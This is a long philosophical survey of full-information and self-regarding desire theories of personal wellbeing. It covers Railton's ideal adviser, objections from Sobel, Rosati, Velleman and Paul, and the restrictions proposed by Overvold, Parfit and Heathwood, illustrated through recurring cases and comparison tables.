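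Railton keeps the full information but changes the question. He imagines giving a person, A, "unqualified cognitive and imaginative powers" and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+, and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's place. *Facts and Values*, published the same year, defines a person's good as "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he looked at his present life with full and vivid knowledge of it and of himself, and were "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". Philosophers call A+ an ideal adviser. Lonnie's adviser would not need to see a doctor himself, but he could still want Lonnie to see one. He may love the tea, but he knows how it would taste to Lonnie and how quickly Lonnie could learn to like it, so tonight he would want Lonnie to want water.

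The accounts differ in how much information they require, how vivid it must be, what reasoning they also require, and who the informed self wants things for. The table's last column gives the drink each account seems to favour.

| Account | Information | Vividness | Reasoning | Wants things for | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick (factual version) | All consequences of every option | Felt as well as foreseen | Comparison of all options now | Itself | Water |
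| Rawls | All relevant facts | What each plan would be like | Careful choice of a long-term plan | Itself | Water, or tea in time |
| Brandt | Science of the day and public evidence | As vivid as possible, and repeated | Logic | Itself | Milk still counts if the craving survives |
| Harsanyi | All relevant facts | No separate requirement | Greatest possible care, in a suitable state of mind | Itself | Water |
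| Griffin | Enough to appreciate the object | Insight into the object | Freedom from logical error | Itself | Water, or tea after training |
| Full information without an adviser | Everything | Experience of every possible life | Instrumental rationality | Itself | Tea |
| Railton | Everything | Complete and vivid | Instrumental rationality | Its actual self | Water |

Railton thinks water is good for Lonnie because of the facts about Lonnie, including his tastes, that the adviser would take into account, not because of the adviser's wishes. He compares an ideally informed person who puts the probability of a certain rate of radioactive decay at one in five. The physical facts explain that estimate, not the reverse. This brings Railton's view closer to an evidential one than its definition suggests, although many of the facts behind the adviser's verdict concern what Lonnie wants or could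 come to want.

### Whether the adviser can be trusted

The adviser version may not fully escape the conditional fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes someone whose strongest desire is never to become less intelligent, and who would rather die than decline. Her adviser shares this desire. Ending up in the actual person's condition would be a terrible decline for the adviser, so the adviser would want to die if she were in it. This is obviously bad advice, because the actual person has not declined.

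One repair is to make the actual person's current intelligence the standard, so that the adviser wants only to be no less intelligent than that. Another is to have the adviser reason as if she is, and always has been, the actual person, instead of imagining that she changes into that person. Either repair seems to deal with this case. Railton had already admitted that giving someone so much information might disturb the desires we want to learn about, so he advised caution.

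Shemmer raises the different worry that an adviser needs some standard for turning its own wants into advice. If John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, that is no evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Likewise, an adviser may want leisure for itself and hard work for its actual self, but it doesn't follow that hard work would be good for that person. Heathwood imagines an adviser so disgusted by its actual self's ignorance that it wishes that self ill. To avoid this, Richard Arneson stipulates that the adviser aims only to advance the wellbeing of the person it advises. But the theory was supposed to explain what wellbeing is, and now we need to know that before we can say what the adviser would want. Shemmer suggests instead that someone the person has good reason to trust must at least be able to see a justification for the advice. This rules out some bad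 advice without assuming a theory of wellbeing, but it does not guarantee that the adviser cares about the person.

### What a person could find compelling

Railton's demand that a person's good should not be alien to them is known as the resonance requirement. In *Facts and Values* he ties a person's good to what they would find "in some degree compelling or attractive" if they were rational and aware. This rules out goods that would not attract a person however well they understood them, though being attractive is not enough to make something good. Water meets the requirement even though Lonnie finds it unappealing, because he would want it if he knew what was wrong with him. But the condition that the person be rational and aware also weakens the requirement, since almost anything might attract a person if we changed them enough.

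Railton tries to connect the adviser's verdict with what moves the actual person. Suppose a woman wants something but wonders whether it is good for her. If she learned that she would still want herself to want it if she knew everything, she would presumably worry less. If she learned the opposite, she would worry more and probably feel this as a reason against going ahead. Railton allows that neither reason nor logic may require her to respond this way, and that the effect may be "merely psychological". She might not respond at all, and Rosati has argued that she could deny that the fully informed person is really her. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that if Railton appeals to her present desires, her good is no longer independent of her state of mind, and if he appeals to those of her ideal self, her good may not move her.

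Neither resonance nor information guarantees that what a person wants will be admirable. Railton accepts that some people might need cruel or philistine things to flourish. He would call these things morally bad or aesthetically worthless, but he would not deny that they could be good for those people.

It is also unclear how information could change what someone wants for its own sake. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* points out that if the adviser gains only facts and skill at choosing means, it should keep the actual person's ultimate ends, and then there seems to be little reason to consult it. Railton apparently replied in conversation that learning so much could change a person's ultimate ends too. But some such changes would carry no authority. If learning every fact about snails made people want to count blades of grass, it is hard to see why counting grass would be good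 for anyone who has not studied snails. A defender can accept the conclusion and add that we have little reason to think human psychology works this way.

The case of the snails shows a trade-off that every version of the condition faces. With too little information, people keep desires that rest on mistakes, as Lonnie does when he orders the milk. But someone with complete information may have wants that have little to do with the person we started with. Sobel and Rosati argue that nobody could occupy such a standpoint. Railton is more hopeful, because we can often say how a person's desires would change if they learned one or two things, and a long series of such changes might lead to A+. He admits that this works only if the order of learning makes no difference, which he calls a big "if".

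Fumagalli requires only the accurate information and careful judgement that real people can manage, and Heathwood thinks no information condition is needed. A modest condition is enough for Lonnie. A pharmacist could tell him in one sentence that he is dehydrated, and he would lose interest in the milk while remaining much the same man. A surveyor's report would likewise correct Irena's ignorance of the mould in her grandmother's house. Whether she would come to love life in the city is more like whether Lonnie would come to love the tea. She may have to live there for years to find out, and by then she may have become someone who wants different things.

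## Objections to requiring full information

Irena can find out what it is like to grow old in her village or in the city, but not both. Railton's adviser, a fully informed version of Irena, knows both. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that nobody could have such knowledge in a form that allowed a fair comparison, and that theories requiring it are unworkable. Four other philosophers published related objections between 1988 and 1995. Some of the objections apply only to a person who knows everything, while others also apply to someone who has just taken care to get the facts right.

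### Living every life

Sobel's argument runs roughly like this:

1. To have a fully informed preference between two lives, a person must properly grasp both.
2. Only someone who has lived certain lives can properly grasp them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as she would have done otherwise.
4. So there are pairs of lives that no single person could properly grasp.
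5. So nobody could have a fully informed preference between the lives in such a pair, and a theory that defines a person's good by those preferences cannot say which life is better for her.

The second premise is easiest to accept for tastes. In his later defence of idealisation, Sobel describes someone who would love pineapple but has no desire for it because they have never tried it. Tasting the fruit would inform them better than any description. He traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who trusted the preferences of people fully acquainted with both options. Such acquaintance is much harder to get with a forty-year marriage than with a fruit, because the marriage takes decades to experience and changes the people in it.

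An adviser who tried to get acquainted with every life open to Irena by living each in turn, remembering the earlier ones, could not experience the later ones as Irena would. Suppose the adviser starts with the city, where she spends decades designing bridges and managing her own money. When she then lives in the village, she cannot learn what it is like for Irena, who has never lived anywhere else. The adviser will resent handing her money over to her brothers, while Irena has never handled money and does not miss it. Starting with the village is no better, because the adviser would then arrive in the city with memories of having already grown old.

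Sobel thinks amnesia offers a more plausible model:

1. The adviser lives the city life from beginning to end.
2. She loses all memory of it.
3. She lives the village life as someone who has known nothing else.
4. She does the same for every other life open to Irena.
5. All the memories return, and she decides which life she prefers.

The last step can reintroduce the distortion that the amnesia was meant to prevent, because suddenly remembering a life is different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed. The adviser remembers being content to let her brothers handle the money, but she now also remembers running an office, and that contentment may look to her like ignorance.

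Sobel also suspects that the process might drive the adviser insane. Stipulating that she stays sane might leave no suitable adviser. As crazy88, who co-wrote a LessWrong post on whether Sobel's objections also apply to a proposal for AI, points out, anyone similar enough to Irena to set the standard for her good might be bound to go mad. This worry seems weaker than the one about memory, since Railton has already given the adviser unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, though every power she needs makes her less like Irena.

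One reply to the worry about memory is that people often compare things they cannot experience together. Nobody can attend fully to the tastes of chocolate and strawberry ice cream at the same moment, yet most people know which they like better. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that comparing lives is different. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that eating liquorice ice cream rather than peach does not change someone's tastes. But a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is a choice about which sensibilities to have. To appreciate either life fully, one must be a certain sort of person from the start. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to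 base a preference.

Norlin seems right that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. With a good enough memory, the adviser might be able to tell which life felt more pleasant. But the theory depends on which life she prefers, and requiring her to prefer whichever felt better would turn the theory into hedonism.

Sobel thinks the problem arises because full information removes limitations that play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). Murphy compares this to an objection to John Rawls's theory of justice, in which imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Critics said such people were too detached from any particular life to choose at all.

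### Knowing about a life without living it

A defender can also reject the second premise. Most people who have never had a kidney stone know that it hurts more than a headache. Perhaps the adviser could likewise learn every fact about village life without living there, including how Irena would feel each day and how much she would want what she had.

This reply works best for a theory that doesn't need an adviser, because it makes the adviser's role unclear. If she only reports which of Irena's desires each life would satisfy, and how strong they would be, those desires settle the matter and the adviser's own preference adds nothing. If she forms her own preference from the facts, she may make the same mistake as someone who judges pineapple from reading about it.

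### Disagreement between advisers

Even if one adviser could compare every life, Irena would have several advisers. Her fully informed self at twenty may want something different for her than her fully informed self at seventy. Crediting one adviser with special insight because of her age looks arbitrary, and crazy88 adds that claiming the advisers would all agree needs its own defence. Combining their preferences requires comparing the strength of a wish at twenty with that of a wish at seventy. Rosati cites Gibbard, who defends the view, which he found in Sidgwick and other nineteenth-century writers, that comparisons within one life are as problematic as comparisons between people.

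Sobel's last objection is that the adviser might conclude that Irena would be better off dead. Someone used to perfect knowledge might see an ordinary life the way most of us would see our own after a severe brain injury. Death can sometimes be in a person's interest, but here the adviser would be judging Irena's life by how far it falls short of the adviser's own. One suggested repair for a similar case is that the adviser reason as if she had always been the actual person. That may work here too, but she would have to set aside the experience of better lives that full information gave her.

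### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati's other argument grants that a coherent adviser exists and asks why Irena should care what she wants. People imagine a better-informed version of themselves because they think they could judge their options well if they had enough information about all of them at once. Rosati calls this the bird's-eye point of view. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

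1. Nothing is good for a person unless it connects with what she cares about. If it does not attract her directly, then learning that she would want it for herself under the right conditions should at least have some pull on her.
2. Becoming fully informed would change a person's traits, including what she cares about.
3. So the actual person may have no reason to care what the fully informed one wants for her.
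4. So what the fully informed one wants does not settle what is good for the actual person.

Norlin illustrates this with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathise with her friends to understand fully how uncomfortable this makes them, and so will probably want her to stop. But if she lacks empathy herself, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him who is obsessed with chocolate wants him to.

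Shemmer gives a harsher case. A gay man's fully informed self has tried a relationship with a woman, and now prefers such relationships and feels disgust at his former ones. The informed self accepts that marrying a woman would do the actual man no good at present, but wants him to start changing his desires. He says that the delight he now feels is of a kind the actual man has felt before and would like to feel again. The actual man has no way to check this, and it is hard to see why he should take the advice. The case also suggests that idealisation could introduce traits the actual person has good reason to reject.

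Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes full information would bring are beneficial, and so do not undermine the adviser's authority. This may be true of empathy, but a defender needs to explain what makes the changes beneficial. If they are beneficial because they improve the person's wellbeing, the reply assumes an answer to what improves her wellbeing, which the adviser was supposed to settle. If they are beneficial because she would welcome them now, then which advisers to trust depends on her present attitudes.

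Rosati also complains that the theory identifies people with their current motives and so ignores their ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu has a better answer to this complaint, as he would count those ideals among a person's motives. A blunt woman who wishes she were kinder would then have a reason of her own to listen to an empathetic adviser, though one who is happy as she is still would not.

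Rosati is less categorical about authority than her argument may suggest. She allows that the adviser need not be the same person as Irena in the ordinary sense, as long as the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made Irena want a bird's-eye view. Norlin adds that whether real people would care about their advisers' wishes is an empirical question. Many probably would, at least when the advice concerned mould or medicine. For the theory to work, they must also care about the rest of the advice, or there must be some reason why their indifference would not matter.

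### Two reasons for wanting information

*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) traces the appeal of these theories to two intuitions and argues that Brandt and Railton cannot do justice to both. One is that a person's good depends on her own motivations. Loeb finds this link undeniably attractive, partly because it explains why people take an interest in their own good. Someone who rejects the link could explain that interest by saying that everyone desires their own good, whatever it turns out to be. Loeb replies that it is unclear why anyone would have this desire if their good might be unconnected to their other motives.

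The second intuition is that people are better judges of their good when they know more. If facts about Irena's good exist independently of her motives, information helps her discover them, but this contradicts the first intuition. If her good instead consists in whatever she would want after learning everything, learning helps determine her good rather than discover it. Each new fact may also move her further from her original motives, which were what made the good hers.

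The best reply is that the two intuitions agree in many cases, including Lonnie's. The pharmacist's warning improves his preference by the standard of what he already wants, including getting well.

Intuitions diverge when information changes what someone wants for its own sake. Shemmer imagines a person whose fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The informed self wants the actual self to convert too. Since an equally well-informed person could have remained an unbeliever, the information alone gives the actual self no reason to convert.

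Shemmer extends this to tastes. Suppose someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and his informed self tries vanilla and prefers it. Shemmer thinks that the tasting caused the preference without justifying it, and that the informed self may recommend vanilla only if it serves something the actual person already wants or should want. This seems too strict, because a friend who says "try the vanilla, you'd love it" has given good advice if the prediction is true. But the advice may be good because the person will want vanilla once he has tasted it, and we don't need a fully informed adviser to explain that.

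### What vividness does

Gibbard's objection in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) uses the example of a man who would be too disgusted to eat with other people if he vividly pictured what goes on inside their bodies. The man already knows how digestion works, so picturing it would not correct a false belief or reveal anything relevant to whether dinner with friends is worth having. But on an account like Brandt's, his resulting preference for eating alone would count as the informed one.

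Sidgwick's version of the condition suggests a reply. He wanted people to feel in advance what each option would be like for them, so they should vividly imagine only the experiences it would involve. Lonnie should imagine the bad night he would have if he drank milk, but the man in Gibbard's example can leave out other people's intestines because they aren't normally part of his experience of dinner.

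This restriction specifies which facts to make vivid, but not how to present them. Velleman objected that people always take in a fact through some particular representation, such as a sentence or an image, and that different representations can motivate them differently. In Brandt's example, a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles should ask himself whether he would want the job after cognitive psychotherapy, the repeated and vivid exposure to facts described earlier. Suppose one version of the therapy gives him the annual probability of a serious earthquake and another shows him film of a collapsed motorway. If both are accurate, but he would accept the job after seeing the figure and refuse it after seeing the film, there is no single answer to what he would prefer if he vividly represented the facts.

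Even if he sees both, the result may depend on which he sees first or how often he sees each. Loeb adds that repetition can itself leave people bored, bitter or indifferent. Velleman also points out that nobody can know everything, so fully informing a person would require altering their psychology. Many different alterations would work, and the resulting people might want different things. A theorist needs a reason for choosing one alteration, and the fact that its results seem right is a poor reason if the theory is meant to explain which results are right.

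### Transformative experience

L. A. Paul raised a later form of the difficulty, about ordinary people's decisions, in *Transformative Experience* (2014). An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and they could have learned this only by having it. It is personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or sense of who they are. Paul's best-known real-life example is having a first child, which is often both.

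On the usual theory of rational choice, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome of an option and weights it by how likely the outcome is:

EV(option) = Σ p(outcome) · v(outcome).

Suppose Irena is deciding whether to have a child. She can estimate many of the probabilities, but if she cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, she cannot assign values to v by imagining parenthood. And if parenthood will change what she cares about, she must also decide whether to use her current values or the ones she will have later. Paul suggested that people can instead choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become.

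An obvious reply is that people can ask parents, or look at surveys of how satisfied parents are. Paul worries that someone who relies on these alone gives up deciding from her own point of view. That may be acceptable, since people already take medicines based on trials in strangers.

A preference satisfaction theorist might answer that Paul has described a limit on what Irena can find out, and that one life may still be better for her even if she will never know which. This answers the epistemic half of the problem but not the personal half. Irena, like the person in Parfit's example who stays in with *King Lear*, might be glad of whichever life she got. If so, even an adviser who knew every fact about both lives could not use those facts to decide whether to go by the preferences she would have in one life or in the other.

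### Comparing lives two at a time

Sobel later became more hopeful. When he reprinted his 1994 paper in a 2016 book, he added a postscript doubting that the theory needs to fit so much experience into a single consciousness. King (2019) reviewed the book in *From Valuing to Value* and found it frustrating that one chapter defends full information as well motivated while another offers so little hope of specifying it. The postscript offers two ways to ease this tension.

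One option is to compare lives in pairs, without comparing every possible pair. In *From Valuing to Value*, another review of the book, Bramble doubts that such comparisons would add up to a reasonably detailed ranking. Some difficulties are minor. Irena might be unable to choose between lives X and Y, or between Y and Z, but clearly prefer X to Z. A scoring rule that gives two points for a win and one for a tie would still rank them, with 3 points for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z.

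A more serious problem is that the judge's preferences can change from one comparison to the next. Suppose Irena could leave the village at any age from twenty to sixty. Leaving at fifty-nine is much like leaving at sixty, so one person could fairly compare the two, and a chain of forty such comparisons connects the earliest departure to the latest. But the versions of Irena who leave late have spent most of their lives in the village, and each may prefer to have stayed a year longer. Those who leave early are city people, and each may prefer to have left a year sooner. The chain would then rank both extremes above the middle without settling which extreme is better, and that is the comparison Sobel originally argued nobody could make.

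Sobel also suggests judging each life separately, by how far it satisfies the preferences the person has within it. If a life were "74 percent satisfied", that figure would measure how good it was for the person. With such theories, which he calls isolatable, comparing two lives doesn't require anyone to live both or remember either from outside.

The choice of measure matters, however. Suppose that in the village Irena would have ten equally strong desires and satisfy nine, while in the city she would have a hundred and satisfy seventy. The percentage satisfied is higher in the village (90% against 70%), but the total defined at the start of this report, satisfied desires minus frustrated ones, is higher in the city (40 against 8). Bramble raises a deeper objection when he asks how someone's preferences about her own life can be informed enough to have authority if she knows little about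 the lives she could have led instead. Irena may be content to let her brothers handle her money only because she has never seen a woman handle her own. A defender can answer that her contentment still counts, but this gives up much of the original reason for requiring information.

### Accepting that some lives have no ranking

Instead of looking for a single correct way to inform Irena, a theorist could accept that there are many. Let K be the set of acceptable ways, which differ in the order of the facts, the images that convey them and her age when she learns them. Then

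x is better for her than y if and only if, for every k in K, she would prefer x to y after k.

Suppose that K has ten members. After any of them, Irena would prefer her grandmother's house without mould to the same house with it, so the house without mould is better for her. But she would prefer the city after six of them and the village after the other four, so neither is better for her. They are not exactly equal in value either. If they were, a small rise in her city salary would make the city better for her than the village, but she might still prefer the village after the same four.

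Vagueness alone does not count against a theory of wellbeing. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, and a theory that ranked every pair of lives precisely might be less believable for doing so. But Shemmer argues that if a theory defines a person's good by the outcome of a procedure, that procedure must have a determinate outcome, though he allows that it may not always choose between good options.

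The difficulty is that the gaps are extensive, and most of them are likely to concern careers, marriages and children, where people most want to know what would be good for them. The definition also depends on what K includes. If it includes ways of informing Irena that would drive her mad, or that dwell on other people's digestion, the ten versions of her might not agree even about the mould. Nor does unanimity answer Rosati's objection, because if all ten versions have stopped caring about what Irena cares about, their agreement gives her no more reason to listen to them.

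### Requiring less information

Norlin argues that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. He thinks Rosati might accept a condition that required a person to know only everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. Fumagalli's requirement of accurate information and careful judgement is similar. The table shows how much of each objection remains when we weaken the condition in this way.

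| Objection | Complete information | Accurate information and careful judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No one can live and compare every life | Applies | Mostly avoided, as the person need not have lived the alternatives |
| Advisers of different ages disagree | Applies | Applies, since informed people also change their minds with age |
| The adviser thinks the person better off dead | Applies | Avoided, as the person's abilities stay the same |
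| The person need not care what the adviser wants | Applies | Much weaker, as she keeps most of her traits |
| Information changes the motives that made the good hers | Applies | Applies when facts change what she wants for its own sake |
| Vividness and presentation affect the result | Applies | Applies |
| Transformative choices | The adviser knows what each life is like, but may still face conflicting preferences | Applies |

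For real people, the most common problem is how information is presented. A surgeon can tell a patient that 90 in 100 people survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die, and some patients will agree to it only if they hear the first version. Careful judgement helps here, because a patient who compares the two statements can see that they describe the same risk, and so has a reason to distrust a preference that depends on the wording. Comparison helps the professor less, because the film and the probability convey different things about the same danger.

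Defenders of a modest condition must also specify how much information is enough, and learning more does not always bring someone closer to the preference she would have with full information. Suppose Irena learns about the mould and decides to move. She then learns that a builder could remove it for a month's wages, and decides to stay. Then she learns that her brothers, who hold the money, would refuse to pay, and she decides to move. Each fact is accurate, and she considers each carefully. Requiring full information avoids this problem because she would have nothing further to learn. A defender of the modest condition can require Irena to have every fact she could reasonably obtain that would change her mind, and admit that her informed preference may still be mistaken because of facts she could not find out.

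## Counting only preferences about one's own life

A person can know every relevant fact and still choose what is worse for himself. Thomas Schwartz's chapter in the 1982 collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* describes a father and daughter who both badly need medical treatment, which he can afford for only one of them. He prefers that she have it, and more information would not change this because he already understands the situation fully. If whatever satisfies his preferences is good for him, her treatment is better for him than his own would be. Schwartz calls this consequence preposterous.

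Many philosophers conclude that the theory should count only preferences that are, in some sense, about the person's own life. This is the self-regarding condition, which removed the clinic abroad from Irena's total. It is meant to allow for self-sacrifice and to exclude desires for things that seem to have nothing to do with the person who wants them.

### The argument from self-sacrifice

Overvold (1980), in *Self-Interest and the Concept of Self-Sacrifice*, argued against theories that identify a person's interest with what he most wants to do, all things considered. His argument runs as follows:

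1. An act of self-sacrifice is voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest.
2. If an act is voluntary, it is the one the agent most wants to do.
3. On these theories, whatever an informed agent most wants to do is in his interest.
4. So no voluntary and informed act is against the agent's interest.
5. So self-sacrifice is impossible.

In Overvold's example, a man who is not rich wants more than anything for his four sons to attend an expensive private college. His only real asset is a huge life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons all graduate and live happily. This looks like a clear case of sacrifice, but the theory implies that he did what was best for himself.

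The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint in 1977, accusing such theories of "definitional egoism". We should have to observe people to find out whether they are selfish. Richard Brandt, who had once defended a desire theory, conceded Overvold's point in the 1982 collection.

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replied that the argument works against only one way of ranking lives. In the version Overvold attacks, the best life for a person is the one he prefers after surveying those open to him. A theorist can instead add up the desires satisfied within each life and subtract those frustrated. Suppose the father's death satisfies his wish for his sons, worth 50, and frustrates desires worth 20 in his last hours, for a total of +30. If he lives, the wish is frustrated, which counts as −50, but over the following decades he satisfies other desires worth a net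 300, for a total of +250. He prefers to die but would be better off living, so the theory can count his death as a self-sacrifice without excluding any of his desires.

Heathwood's example of a good Samaritan suggests that someone could vividly understand these totals and still prefer the lower one. The Samaritan must choose between two futures. In one, she lives in decadence, wants nothing else, and does not mind that everyone around her is miserable. In the other, she toils, hates it, and does not care that everyone else flourishes. She chooses the toil because of what she cares about now, although she knows it will satisfy far fewer of her desires.

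### Trolley Variation and Pig Slice

Two cases from Heathwood's *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019) show how far this reply works. In Trolley Variation, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill only you. You reflect that each of the five matters as much as you do, and you pull the lever. You prefer this outcome, but you would surely have been better off alive. Adding up desires explains why, because your death prevents you from having and satisfying any later desires.

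Parfit's preferred version of the theory, which counts only global preferences, cannot explain it in this way. Your preference for a short life that ends heroically is about your life as a whole, so that version seems to count it.

Pig Slice involves a much smaller sacrifice. You and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You tell a white lie, saying you're full, and your friend takes it. You crave the slice all evening, but you still prefer that your friend had it, because you think that was the right and selfless thing to do. Eating it would have had no bad effects. If your craving has a strength of 5 and your wish that your friend have the slice has a strength of 6, giving it away scores +1 and eating it scores −1. Nothing later in your life changes the result, so the theory implies that you acted in your best interest.

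Heathwood's 2011 paper discusses a similar case, in which Alice volunteers at a soup kitchen on a Friday night although she badly wants to go to a disco with her friends. He judges how good the disco would be for her, like the party in Parfit's *King Lear* example, by the desires she would have there, such as the desire to keep dancing with her partner. These may be much stronger than her desires about the disco while serving soup. Likewise, if you had eaten the slice, you might have enjoyed it so much that your wish to give it away faded. We can stipulate that neither change would happen, but Heathwood thought this would make it far less clear that Alice was sacrificing anything. By 2019 he treated Pig Slice as a real problem for the theory. His solution is to count only desires for things that genuinely attract the person, whatever the desires are about.

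### The stranger who recovers

In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger who is believed to have a fatal disease. You feel sympathy and strongly want the stranger to be cured. You never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without your knowing. If every desire counts, the recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit finds implausible. Adding up your desires doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the recovery satisfies one of them and frustrates none.

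Your ignorance of the recovery may explain part of this reaction. Heathwood finds it more plausible that you benefit if you learn of the cure, so one could count only the satisfied desires that people know are satisfied. But then a spouse's affair would not harm you as long as you never found out and it affected nothing else you cared about. Many people hold the theory partly because they think such deceptions are bad for us. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, also doubts that awareness makes the difference. He thinks that even if you had never stopped hoping for the cure and then heard about it, it would not make you better off just because you wanted it.

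Barrett separates the problem of desires that aren't about your own life from the problem of pointless desires, such as wanting exactly 92 friends. That desire is about your own life but hardly worth having. Wanting a sick stranger to recover is sensible, and a fully informed and rational person could want it too. Counting only what people would want if they were better informed or more rational therefore does not exclude it.

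### Four ways to draw the line

When Sidgwick discussed the desire theory, he considered only what a man desires "for himself—not benevolently for others" (quoted in Heathwood). This test depends on whom the person wants the thing for, so it excludes both your hope for the stranger and your wish that your friend have the pizza.

Overvold's test depends on what the person wants. In his 1982 chapter, a desire is relevant to a person's interest only if the person is an essential part of its object. More exactly, if S desires that p, the desire counts only if

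for any time t, p can obtain at t only if S exists at t,

where the "only if" is a matter of logic. Your being in pain, knowing something or climbing a mountain all require you to exist. The stranger's recovery does not.

By itself, this condition is easy to get round. A man's desire that his present wife be happy meets it, because she can be his present wife only while he is alive. Almost any desire could meet it if we redescribed it as a desire to live in a world where the desired thing happens. Overvold therefore adds that S must have the desire because of his own involvement. A husband's desire to make his wife happy doesn't count if he has it only because he wants her to be happy, but it does if he would have little interest in her happiness unless he brought it about.

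People often want something partly for themselves and partly for other reasons. To separate these reasons, Overvold asks what a fully informed person would choose if he had only the desires whose objects essentially include him. This risks a version of the conditional fallacy that Shope found in Rawls. A man without independent concern for his wife's happiness might not want to live with her. The test would then imply that living with her does him no good, because it has removed the concern that made him want her company.

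Parfit's Success Theory counts all of a person's desires about their own life, whether or not satisfying them affects how the life feels. He explains which desires these are mainly through examples. An exile who cannot contact his children wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never hears of it, Parfit thinks this is not bad for him. But suppose the exile had tried hard to give his children a good start, and their lives go badly partly because of his mistakes. One has an education that makes him unemployable, another has a breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief. Parfit thinks this is bad for the exile even if he never learns of it, because he wanted to be a successful parent and was not.

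The exile might claim that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, and that this is a desire about his own life. Parfit compares this to a Cambridge change, in which new statements become true of a thing although nothing has really happened to it. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut. The comparison explains why the avalanche leaves the exile's life as it was. But the son's thefts, far away and years later, do not really change the exile either. The thefts seem to matter because they result from something he did, so desires about one's own life apparently include desires about how one's efforts turn out.

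The last approach is to exclude desires by motive. When comparing pleasures, Mill set aside preferences that came from a feeling of moral obligation, and Harriet Baber does the same in her account of wellbeing. Brandt mentions excluding altruistic desires in his 1979 book. A restriction by motive needs to cover both kinds, because a desire can be selfless without being moral. Schwartz gives the example of a Mafia godfather who happily makes sacrifices so that his son can prosper in crime. He adds that ignoring every preference that involves other people would go too far, because it can be good for someone to marry or to see a doctor.

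### The same cases under each restriction

The table applies the four restrictions to the cases so far and to some new ones. Trolley Variation and Pig Slice each have two rows, because in both cases you might want the other people to benefit, or want to be someone who does the right thing.

| Desire | Sidgwick: for oneself | Overvold: requires one's existence | Parfit: about one's life | No moral or altruistic motive |
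|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the stranger recover | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| That one's children flourish | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| To be a successful parent | Counts if for oneself | Counts during one's lifetime | Counts, even after death | Counts if the motive is, say, pride |
| That one's team win | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Trolley Variation: that the five live | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
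| Trolley Variation: to do the right thing | Unclear | Counts | Counts | Excluded |
| Pig Slice: that one's friend have the slice | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Pig Slice: to do the right thing | Unclear | Counts | Counts | Excluded |
| To be famous after one's death | Counts | Excluded | Probably counts | Counts |
| To be badly off, out of self-loathing | Unclear | Counts | Counts | Counts |

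Heathwood thinks the case of the football fan refutes both Parfit's restriction and Overvold's. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want things for their own lives, and this desire is as important to who they are. If their team wins, something good seems to have happened to them. A hedonist would count the fan's pleasure in the victory as good for the fan, so it would be odd for a desire theorist not to count the victory itself.

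Overvold has a partial answer. He accepts that satisfying a desire for someone else's good often brings the person feelings of satisfaction, which count because they are the person's own experiences. The fan's delight would count for the same reason. But a fan who celebrated after watching a faked broadcast would then gain just as much as one whose team had won. A theory that treats deception by one's friends as bad in itself should distinguish between these two cases.

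The restriction by motive still counts the fan's preferences, since fans usually act from neither duty nor charity. It works less well for parents. Heathwood thinks devoted parents sometimes benefit when their children do well, even if the parents want this for the children's sake. He thinks the same of people so invested in a just cause that its success is their heart's desire. Excluding all moral and altruistic desires treats these people like someone who does his duty grudgingly.

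Each restriction can also be too weak. Barrett repeats Velleman's objection that nobody can do their duty without existing, so Overvold's test counts the desire to do one's duty even when doing it is ruinous. Overvold's requirement about reasons excludes this desire in someone who just wants the five workers to live, but not in someone who wants to be the kind of person who saves them.

The self-loathing man, who wants to be badly off, is a harder case. Heathwood supposes that this is his only desire. If he is badly off, he has what he wants, so the theory implies that he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so the theory implies that he is badly off. Restricting the theory to desires about one's own life does not remove this contradiction, because his desire is entirely about himself.

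Philosophers disagree about whether posthumous fame can benefit a person. Overvold found it hard to see how anything could contribute to a person's interest once the person no longer existed, and his test excludes such benefits. Parfit argues that if an exile's failure as a parent is bad for him even though he will never know of it, it cannot matter whether he is alive when the failure happens, because death only guarantees that he won't find out. This argument is persuasive for someone who already accepts that unknown failures harm us. Barrett treats posthumous benefit as a separate question, about whether a person must still have a desire when it is satisfied.

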